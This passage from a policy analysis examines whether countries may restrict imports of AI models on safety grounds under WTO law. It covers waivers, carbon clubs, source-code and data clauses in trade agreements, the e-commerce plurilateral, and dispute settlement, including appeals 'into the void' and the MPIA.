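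The ban conflicts with the most-favoured-nation duty and with GATT's general ban on import and export restrictions, so participants asked for a waiver. The jewellery trade magazine JCK, citing the Associated Press, reported that the WTO's goods council agreed to one by consensus on 26 February 2003 because of the "extraordinary humanitarian nature of this issue". The General Council, which acts for the whole membership between ministerial conferences, adopted the waiver on 15 May and backdated it to 1 January. It covered the participants that had requested it and any other member that notified the WTO that it wanted to be included.

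Article IX of the agreement that founded the WTO allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances". A waiver must state when it ends, and it must be reviewed yearly if it lasts more than a year. Formally, approval requires three quarters of the members, which would now be 125 of 166. In practice, members look for consensus first, so one determined opponent can usually block a waiver. The diamond waiver originally ran until the end of 2006, and members renewed it for six years at a time in December 2006, December 2012 and July 2018. The last of these renewals ran until the end of 2024. Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024) lists a request for another on the General Council's agenda for that December.

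The 2003 decision did not settle whether participants needed a waiver, since the general exceptions might also have protected them. Some participants still rely on both. Israel justifies its diamond controls by the waiver and the public morals exception, according to WTO's *Israel #8632 (v.2)*, an entry in the organisation's database of trade restrictions. Japan's entry, WTO's *Japón #3904 (v.6)*, cites the waiver and the general exceptions as a whole.

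A and C could ask for a similar waiver for AI, but it would be much harder to get. Rough diamonds are easy to define. WTO's *Malaysia #6472 (v.3)* (2023) lists three customs categories under Malaysia's licensing scheme. AI is in scanners, cars and online services, so an AI waiver would need to cover GATS as well as GATT, and members would argue over which products to list. The United Nations and the diamond industry also supported the diamond scheme, and few governments wanted to defend the right to buy diamonds from rebels. Many governments have no AI safety law, so they would be voting on whether to let other countries exclude their companies.

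A waiver also does not keep a scheme up to date. The Kimberley Process decides by consensus too, and in November 2025 it failed for the third year running to agree on a broader definition of conflict diamonds, according to *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamond reform* (Mining.com). In EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2025), the EU said that the definition should cover violence by states as well as by rebels. An AI scheme with the same voting rule could keep an outdated definition of dangerous models for years.

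### The steel and aluminium club

Governments that cannot get a waiver may be tempted to form a club without one. On 31 October 2021 the United States and the EU announced plans for an arrangement on steel and aluminium. Its members would reduce the carbon emissions of both industries and restrict market access for "non-participants" whose metal did not meet low-carbon standards. It would also deal with overproduction, mainly in China. The two sides missed their two-year deadline for reaching an agreement.

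*Carbon Border Measures, Environmental Effectiveness and WTO Law Compatibility*, a 2022 research note, explains why a club of this kind would probably breach WTO law. Clean steel from a country outside the club could face a punitive tariff, while equally clean or even dirtier steel from a member would not. Two countries whose mills used the same methods could get different treatment merely because one had joined. Members would probably make flexible, long-term promises to cut emissions, but outsiders would face the tariffs at once. The note draws on the 1998 shrimp ruling and concludes that this unequal treatment would fail under the chapeau.

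Shortly before the announcement, Meyer and Tucker (2021) proposed such a club for steel in *A Pragmatic Approach to Carbon Border Measures*. They suggest that countries with ambitious climate policies charge a common tariff on carbon-intensive imports from everybody else. Each member could cut emissions in its own way, because no single method is politically possible everywhere. For example, the EU has a carbon market, while the United States relies more on regulations and subsidies. Meyer and Tucker accept that a common tariff would almost certainly breach the WTO's basic obligations. They argue that the climate crisis is too urgent to let this determine the design, and that members should renegotiate the rules and interpret the exceptions more generously in the meantime.

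Supporters of an AI club could likewise cite the urgency of AI risk as a reason to change the law, but that does not show that A and C may exclude B under the present rules. A and C would also have to prove necessity, whereas the steel club could rely on the exception for conserving natural resources.

The research note's solution is to set the same emission limits for every plant inside the club and turn them into product standards for all steel, wherever it comes from. According to the note, this would be politically difficult because the members would have to accept strict limits themselves. For AI, A and C could agree on one test for scanners and one inspection procedure for powerful models, apply both at home, and admit any foreign developer that passed. They would lose some leverage over B's government, but they would no longer have to justify admitting a careless developer from C while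 excluding a careful one from B.

### Source code, data and digital products

Trade agreements can also make AI safety rules harder to enforce. Many recent ones have digital trade chapters with clauses that limit what a government may demand from software companies. B can rely on such a clause only if A has signed the same agreement. The table compares the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), and the EU's trade agreement with New Zealand, and gives the year each took effect.

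| Subject | USMCA (2020) | CPTPP (2018) | EU–New Zealand (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code as a condition of sale | Forbids demands for source code and the algorithms expressed in it | Forbids demands for source code, but only for mass-market software outside critical infrastructure | Forbids demands for source code |
| Access for regulators | Allowed for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action | No general permission, but governments may require changes to code so that it complies with the law | Allowed before or after sale, to check compliance with the law |
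| Data crossing borders | Forbids restrictions on business data unless a legitimate public aim makes them necessary | Similar | Forbids listed restrictions, such as a duty to store or process data locally, and protects privacy rules |
| Equal treatment of digital products | Yes | Yes | No such clause |

Source code is the human-readable text of a program. The clauses respond to companies' fear that a government that demands it will pass it on to local competitors. One critic, the digital policy website Bot Populi, argues that a ban on demanding source code would threaten rules on the transparency and accountability of algorithms. Both concerns are reasonable, and whether an agreement can accommodate them depends largely on its exception for regulators.

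Suppose A adopts a firm-based condition and its inspectors want to read the code the developer in B used to train a chatbot. The EU's wording suits A best, because it expressly allows access before a product goes on sale, with safeguards against disclosure. Under the USMCA's wording, A would argue that each licence application leads to a "specific" examination, and B would answer that a demand made of every developer is routine, not specific. The CPTPP gives A's inspectors no such permission. A would have to show that the chatbot was not mass-market software or else rely on the agreement's general exceptions, where it would again face the necessity test.

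A may be able to learn most of what it needs without source code. None of these clauses mentions a model's weights, its training data or the records of its safety tests. Weights are hard to classify as source code, though B might argue under the USMCA that a trained model is an algorithm expressed in code. A has less need to win that argument if it designs its inspections around tests, records and interviews.

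The clauses on data matter most for remote access. When a hospital in A sends images to a model in B, the images cross a border, so a ban on the model also restricts the flow of data. Under the USMCA or the CPTPP, A would have to show that the ban served a legitimate public aim and went no further than necessary. The EU's agreement with New Zealand prohibits particular practices, such as requiring companies to process data locally. It would prohibit a rule that every model must run on servers in A, but probably not a refusal to license one unsafe model.

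The duty to treat digital products equally could restrict A more than anything in its GATS schedule. The USMCA and the CPTPP define digital products to include computer programs and other digitally encoded products made for commercial sale or distribution. Each party must treat another party's digital products no less favourably than like products from domestic developers or developers in a third country. If A and B are both parties, B can challenge a ban on downloaded weights without first proving that they are goods or services. B would have more difficulty challenging a ban on remote access, because the customer receives the model's answers but not the model. The EU's agreement with New Zealand contains no such duty, so a European regulator would face such a claim only under WTO law or another clause.

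### What AI clauses require

Li and Tanita (2024), in *AI-Related Disciplines*, counted 214 regional trade agreements with provisions on digital trade as of November 2023, but only five with provisions specifically on AI. These AI provisions are 150 to 350 words long, and none of them defines AI.

The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in June 2020, was the first enforceable agreement with a separate AI clause. Its parties must try to promote ethical frameworks for trusted, safe and responsible AI, and to consider principles such as transparency, fairness and explainability when writing them. A party that made an honest effort but still had no AI safety law would probably be in compliance.

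Later agreements provide for more cooperation. Australia and Singapore agreed to share research and experience. The UK's agreements with Singapore and New Zealand encourage governments to base AI rules on risk and take part in international discussions. The UK-Singapore agreement also encourages the two governments to share information about laws, enforcement and compliance, which could help A decide whether to trust C's regulator.

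The existing clauses neither oblige a party to admit a safe model nor permit it to exclude an unsafe one. Li and Tanita suggest that agreements could do more by harmonising AI standards or recognising them mutually, which would make it cheaper for developers to enter new markets. The existing clauses could prepare for this by letting regulators see each other's work, since they are unlikely to recognise work they have not seen.

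### The Agreement on Electronic Commerce

The Agreement on Electronic Commerce is the most ambitious attempt by a group of WTO members to write digital trade rules. It covers topics such as electronic signatures, online fraud and paperless customs forms. It also bans customs duties on electronic transmissions between its parties, which matters more now that the WTO-wide moratorium on these duties has lapsed.

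The Agreement on Electronic Commerce places almost no limits on AI safety rules. Its text, in the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026), has no ban on demanding source code, no guarantee of free data flows and no general duty of equal treatment for digital products. The United States had pushed for such clauses but withdrew its support in October 2023, saying it needed room to regulate technology at home. The parties may return to unresolved issues in future negotiations.

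The text recognises the benefits of letting people use lawful online services of their choice, but states that governments need not adopt any particular measure to achieve this. Parties must also try to adopt measures that protect online consumers, including on the safety of goods and, where applicable, services. If A's AI rules conflicted with one of the agreement's duties, A could rely on the general and security exceptions of GATT and GATS, which the agreement incorporates.

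The agreement also does not help A and C exclude B. Under Article 3, it creates no rights or obligations for WTO members that have not accepted it, and it does not reduce its parties' rights under existing WTO law. If A and C wrote an AI safety agreement modelled on this one, they could bind each other to common tests, but B would keep all its claims under GATT and GATS.

Its supporters asked the General Council in February and December 2025 to add it to the WTO's rules, but failed both times to get the required consensus. At the ministerial conference in Yaoundé on 28 March 2026, 66 members announced that they would apply it among themselves in the meantime. These members account for about 70% of global trade, according to a joint release by DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, and its partners. Kanth (2026), in *MC14*, notes that the United States stayed out, although the first Trump administration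 had pressed for the negotiations in 2017.

The agreement will take effect 30 days after the WTO receives the 45th acceptance. The EU's acceptance counts once for each of its 27 member states, so 18 more acceptances would be enough. Omnitrans' *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (2026) gives mid-2027 as the target. The group has since grown to 67 members, some of which are still at an early stage. Switzerland's Federal Council, for example, opened a public consultation in October 2026 that will run until 28 January 2027.

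India and Pakistan object to how the group is using the WTO. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports on a long debate in the General Council in July. Pakistan complained that the participants wanted the Director-General to receive their acceptances, and the WTO's staff to support the agreement and its disputes, without consulting the other members. It did not object to the agreement's content. India also questioned the legal basis of the committee that would run the agreement, and warned of a precedent with "fundamental ramifications". Brazil and the United States, which usually support deals among some members, also questioned the agreement's status, and the United States said it was "not a WTO agreement".

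The Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, replied that international law allowed the text to be certified and that WTO rules did not prevent it. China and Singapore defended the arrangement. The participants answered India's questions in writing in September, but the argument continued at the next General Council meeting. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that the United States said the Director-General had no authority to act for an agreement that members had blocked, and that the EU disagreed.

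The objectors have a reasonable point about the use of WTO staff and institutions, which belong to all members. But they have not shown that the participants are barred from making an agreement among themselves, and the text does not affect outsiders' rights. An AI safety agreement that excluded outsiders would meet much stronger opposition, because it would take something away from them.

The position could change if WTO members rewrote the rules. In September 2026, India proposed safeguards for agreements among only some members, but *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (Trade β Blog, 2026) leaves open whether India's resistance to such agreements is softening. The United States wants to reform most-favoured-nation treatment. If it succeeded, A and C might no longer need a legal justification for favouring each other's AI, but other countries could use the same freedom to shut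 out AI from A and C.

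## What follows if a restriction is challenged?

If Country B challenges Country A's condition, years will pass before A has to change anything, and A may be able to stop a ruling from ever becoming binding. How much B can achieve depends on which countries A and B are.

### From complaint to retaliation

B first asks A for consultations. If these fail, B asks the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB), in which every WTO member has a seat, to set up a panel. A can block the first request, but the second succeeds unless every member, including B, opposes it. The same rule applies to adopting the panel's report, which becomes binding once the DSB adopts it. Either side may appeal before adoption.

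If A loses, it gets a "reasonable period" to comply. A second panel can decide whether it has complied. If it has not, B can ask the DSB for permission to retaliate by suspending some of its obligations to A, for example by raising tariffs on A's goods. Arbitrators settle any disagreement over the amount of retaliation.

The dates for *US–Gambling* in USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* show how long this can take:

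| Stage | Time limit or guideline | *US–Gambling* |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days | Almost 3 months (from March 2003) |
| Panel | 6 to 9 months | Almost 16 months |
| Appeal | 60 to 90 days | 3 months |
| Period to comply | Up to 15 months | 11½ months |
| Compliance panel | 90 days | 8 months |
| Arbitration over retaliation | 60 days | 5 months (to December 2007) |

Including the gaps between stages, Antigua waited four years and nine months to learn how far it could retaliate, although the two governments spent part of that time on settlement talks. Newer disputes are not always faster. Indonesia requested consultations over the EU's palm oil rules in December 2019 and received a panel report in January 2025. An AI model that A excluded at the start of such a dispute would be obsolete by the end.

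WTO remedies also exclude compensation for past harm. A losing government must change its measure, but the careful developer in B would never recover its lost sales. Retaliation is meant to induce compliance, not to punish, and may not exceed the harm that the measure continues to cause after the deadline for compliance. A could therefore apply an unlawful condition for several years, withdraw it on the last permitted day and owe B nothing. If A instead replaced it with a slightly different condition, B might need another panel to decide whether the new one was lawful.

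### What Antigua won

Antigua asked for permission to impose $3.443 billion a year in trade retaliation. In USTR's *U.S. Oral Statement* (2007), the United States replied that this was nearly four times Antigua's gross domestic product, and that the real harm was at most $0.5 million a year. The arbitrators set the amount at $21 million a year.

Much of the difference came from the arbitrators' assumption about how the United States would have complied. Antigua had calculated what its companies would have earned if the United States had opened its market to all remote gambling. Most of the arbitrators thought the United States could have complied by opening only remote betting on horse races, where it had failed to show equal treatment. The same reasoning could hurt B. Suppose B's developers would sell $50 million of AI a year in A if A dropped every restriction, but only the careful developer,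 with $5 million of those sales, would pass an inspection that A could lawfully require. B's retaliation might then be limited to $5 million a year.

Even $21 million was hard for Antigua to use. The arbitrators' decision, *United States*, put Antigua's imports of American services at about $102 million a year, so it had enough trade to restrict. But Antigua argued that restrictions would raise prices for its own citizens and have virtually no effect on the United States. The arbitrators let it suspend protection for American intellectual property instead, which could mean allowing people to copy American films or software without paying. The United States worried that nobody could keep such copying within the limit.

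The DSB gave its formal permission in January 2013, as Intellectual Property Watch's *Antigua to retaliate against US by suspending IP rights protection* (2013) reports. More than four years later, Antigua was still only threatening to use it. Antigua told the WTO that the United States owed it about $200 million and had offered about $2 million, according to Intellectual Property Watch (2017). But the award only limits how much Antigua may retaliate each year and doesn't require the United States to pay that amount. In January 2025 Antigua said a settlement might take "another generation", the Jamaica Observer's *Antigua believes another generation will be needed to settle WTO dispute* (2025) reports.

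The United States blames Antigua for the delay, saying that Antigua rejected a settlement after talks in 2008, 2013 and 2016 (Antigua News Room, *U.S.: Antigua and Barbuda has made resolving WTO gambling dispute difficult*). Whoever is right, the ruling has done the United States little harm in two decades.

### An appeal that nobody can hear

Unlike Antigua, B might not get a binding ruling, because all seven seats on the Appellate Body are vacant. WTO members fill these seats by consensus, so a single government can prevent every appointment. The United States has done so month after month since December 2019, when too few Appellate Body members remained to hear a new appeal. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports that it blocked the selection process for the hundredth time on 25 September 2026. It did so for the 102nd time on 24 November, when Colombia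 presented the proposal on behalf of 132 members, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

The United States says the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that governments had never accepted, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) argues that limits on the Appellate Body's powers keep the United States from being bound by rules that Congress has not approved.

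*US–Gambling* shows why this complaint has some appeal. The United States says it never meant to open its gambling market, but the Appellate Body found that it had done so under the heading "other recreational services (except sporting)". A government that opened its data processing market in 1994 might object in the same way if judges ruled that it had also let in foreign chatbots. But any court has to apply general words to cases the drafters did not foresee. China lost a dispute over online music on this kind of reading, and it still supports the Appellate Body's return.

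The vacancies let a losing government block a panel's ruling by appealing it. The DSB cannot adopt the panel's report until the appeal is over, and with nobody to hear it, the appeal never ends. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". At a February 2026 meeting, the United States appealed China's victory over clean energy tax credits in this way and blocked appointments for the 95th time (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). The EU and Indonesia both appealed into the void in November 2025, after a panel ruled on EU steel duties. The EU said it had repeatedly asked Indonesia to join the MPIA for that dispute.

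### Who belongs to the MPIA?

Members of the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) have agreed with one another to take appeals to arbitrators and accept the result. The arrangement is based on Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules, which lets governments agree to arbitration. By October 2025 it covered 58 WTO members and 59.5% of world trade, according to MLex's *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement* (2025). Barbados, Liechtenstein and Moldova joined early in 2026.

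Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists several major AI economies as participants, including the EU, China, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore. It does not list the United States, India, South Korea or Taiwan. The MPIA therefore covers many of the governments likely to regulate AI strictly, but not the United States, whose companies make the strongest models.

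Governments outside the MPIA can still agree to arbitrate a single appeal, though a government that expects to lose has little reason to agree. The EU and Turkey did this in 2022 in a dispute over medicines, and the arbitrators finished within the 90 days allowed. The United States did not object to other members using this route, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Comments by WTO Members on the First Article 25 Arbitration Appeal* (2022).

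The prospects for a complaint about an AI condition therefore vary greatly:

| Complaint | Can the loser appeal into the void? | Can the winner retaliate effectively? |
|---|---|---|
| EU against China | No | Yes |
| United States against China | Yes | Yes, but without WTO permission if China appeals |
| China against the United States | Yes | Yes, but without WTO permission if the United States appeals |
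| Small developing country against the EU or China | Not if the small country is also in the MPIA | Rarely |
| Small developing country against the United States | Yes | Rarely |

The first row would also apply if China complained about the EU, for example over CSA2. If the United States complained about a Chinese condition, China could use the American tactic in response, because China's MPIA commitments do not extend to the United States.

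A government that can appeal into the void does not always do so. Indonesia is outside the MPIA, so the EU could have appealed the palm oil ruling into the void, but it let the ruling become binding. Indonesia later asked for permission to retaliate, and the EU adopted amendments on 10 April 2026, according to EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the regular DSB meeting* (2026). In July, the EEAS told the DSB that an objection from the European Parliament had delayed compliance. Indonesia is a large exporter, however, and a small country would do better to find allies, as the four Asian governments did when they challenged the American shrimp ban together.

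### Pressure without a ruling

B can question A in a WTO committee without waiting for a panel, as China did over CSA2 in June 2026. This takes little effort and may influence a law that is still in draft, but it works less well against a settled policy. Every month in the DSB, the United States raises concerns about the EU's approval of genetically modified products, and in April 2026 it complained that the European Commission had authorised only two that year. The United States' *US Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) concludes that decades of raising concerns in WTO committees have not succeeded.

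A powerful government can also impose countermeasures without WTO authorization. The United States has placed additional duties of 25% and 12.5% on many Brazilian products after two investigations under Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974, which it uses against foreign practices it considers unfair. Brazil says the duties breach both GATT and the WTO's dispute rules. The United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel in November 2026. Since 2021, EU law has also allowed the EU to retaliate when an opponent appeals a panel ruling to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal.

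A threat is sometimes enough to make a country drop a measure. On 27 June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services and promised new tariffs within a week. Two days later Canada announced that it would repeal the tax. In August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on access to American chips for every country with digital taxes or regulations that he considered discriminatory. If A depended on American chips to run its own models, such a threat could end its import condition long before a panel met. It could also end a lawful safety test, because the pressure depends on A's vulnerability, not on whether A has broken a rule.

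### Reform talks in late 2026

WTO members promised to have a fully working dispute system by the end of 2024 and missed the deadline. When their ministers met in Yaoundé in March 2026, they made no meaningful progress on reform. Trade β Blog's *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026) finds that members' positions have converged only on making the system easier for developing countries to use, and that differences remain even on that.

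In May the DSB's new chair, Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota of Brazil, moved to restart the talks (Kanth, 2026, *DSB chair moves to restart DSS reform talks*). By September members had agreed that they needed to relearn the system's history and their earlier rounds of discussion, according to Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026). In October and November they held information sessions, not negotiations over a text. The United States had said in April that members should first consider whether a reformed system was possible.

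One subject of the October session was making panel reports final. This would end appeals into the void, so B could be sure of a binding ruling. It would also leave nobody to correct a panel's mistakes, which could hurt A. The Appellate Body overturned parts of the panel rulings on shrimp, asbestos and gambling, each time in favour of the regulating government.

No change appears close. On 30 November the Director-General said that substantive negotiations had not resumed in any area, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). Ministers next meet in 2028. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain inoperative for years.

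### Does legality still matter?

If A is powerful enough, it might conclude that it can ignore WTO law. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, titled a February 2026 speech "Don't Let International Law Get in the Way of Peace and Prosperity". A government that believes AI could cause a catastrophe might take the same view, since the worst outcome of a WTO case would be some tariffs several years later. Governments can also fail to comply with binding rulings. In April 2026 the United States was still filing status reports on a dispute over Japanese steel that it had lost in 2001.

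The opposing view is that most governments still treat the rules as worth following. In *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, Howse is less pessimistic than some about the WTO's future without an Appellate Body. Governments continue to bring cases, and a panel report can help them negotiate even before it is binding. After a panel ruled on Turkey's restrictions on Chinese electric vehicles in July 2026, Turkey and China asked the DSB to delay its decision on the report while they looked for a solution. The EU changed its palm oil rules even though it could have blocked the ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body.

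The sceptics are right that a small country can do little to force the United States to comply, but the same is not true against every government that might regulate AI. If A belongs to the MPIA, another participant can obtain a binding ruling against it, and a large participant can make non-compliance expensive. Besides market access, A wants B to pass a safety law, admit inspectors and share information about dangerous models. B has less reason to cooperate if A is breaking its promises to B.
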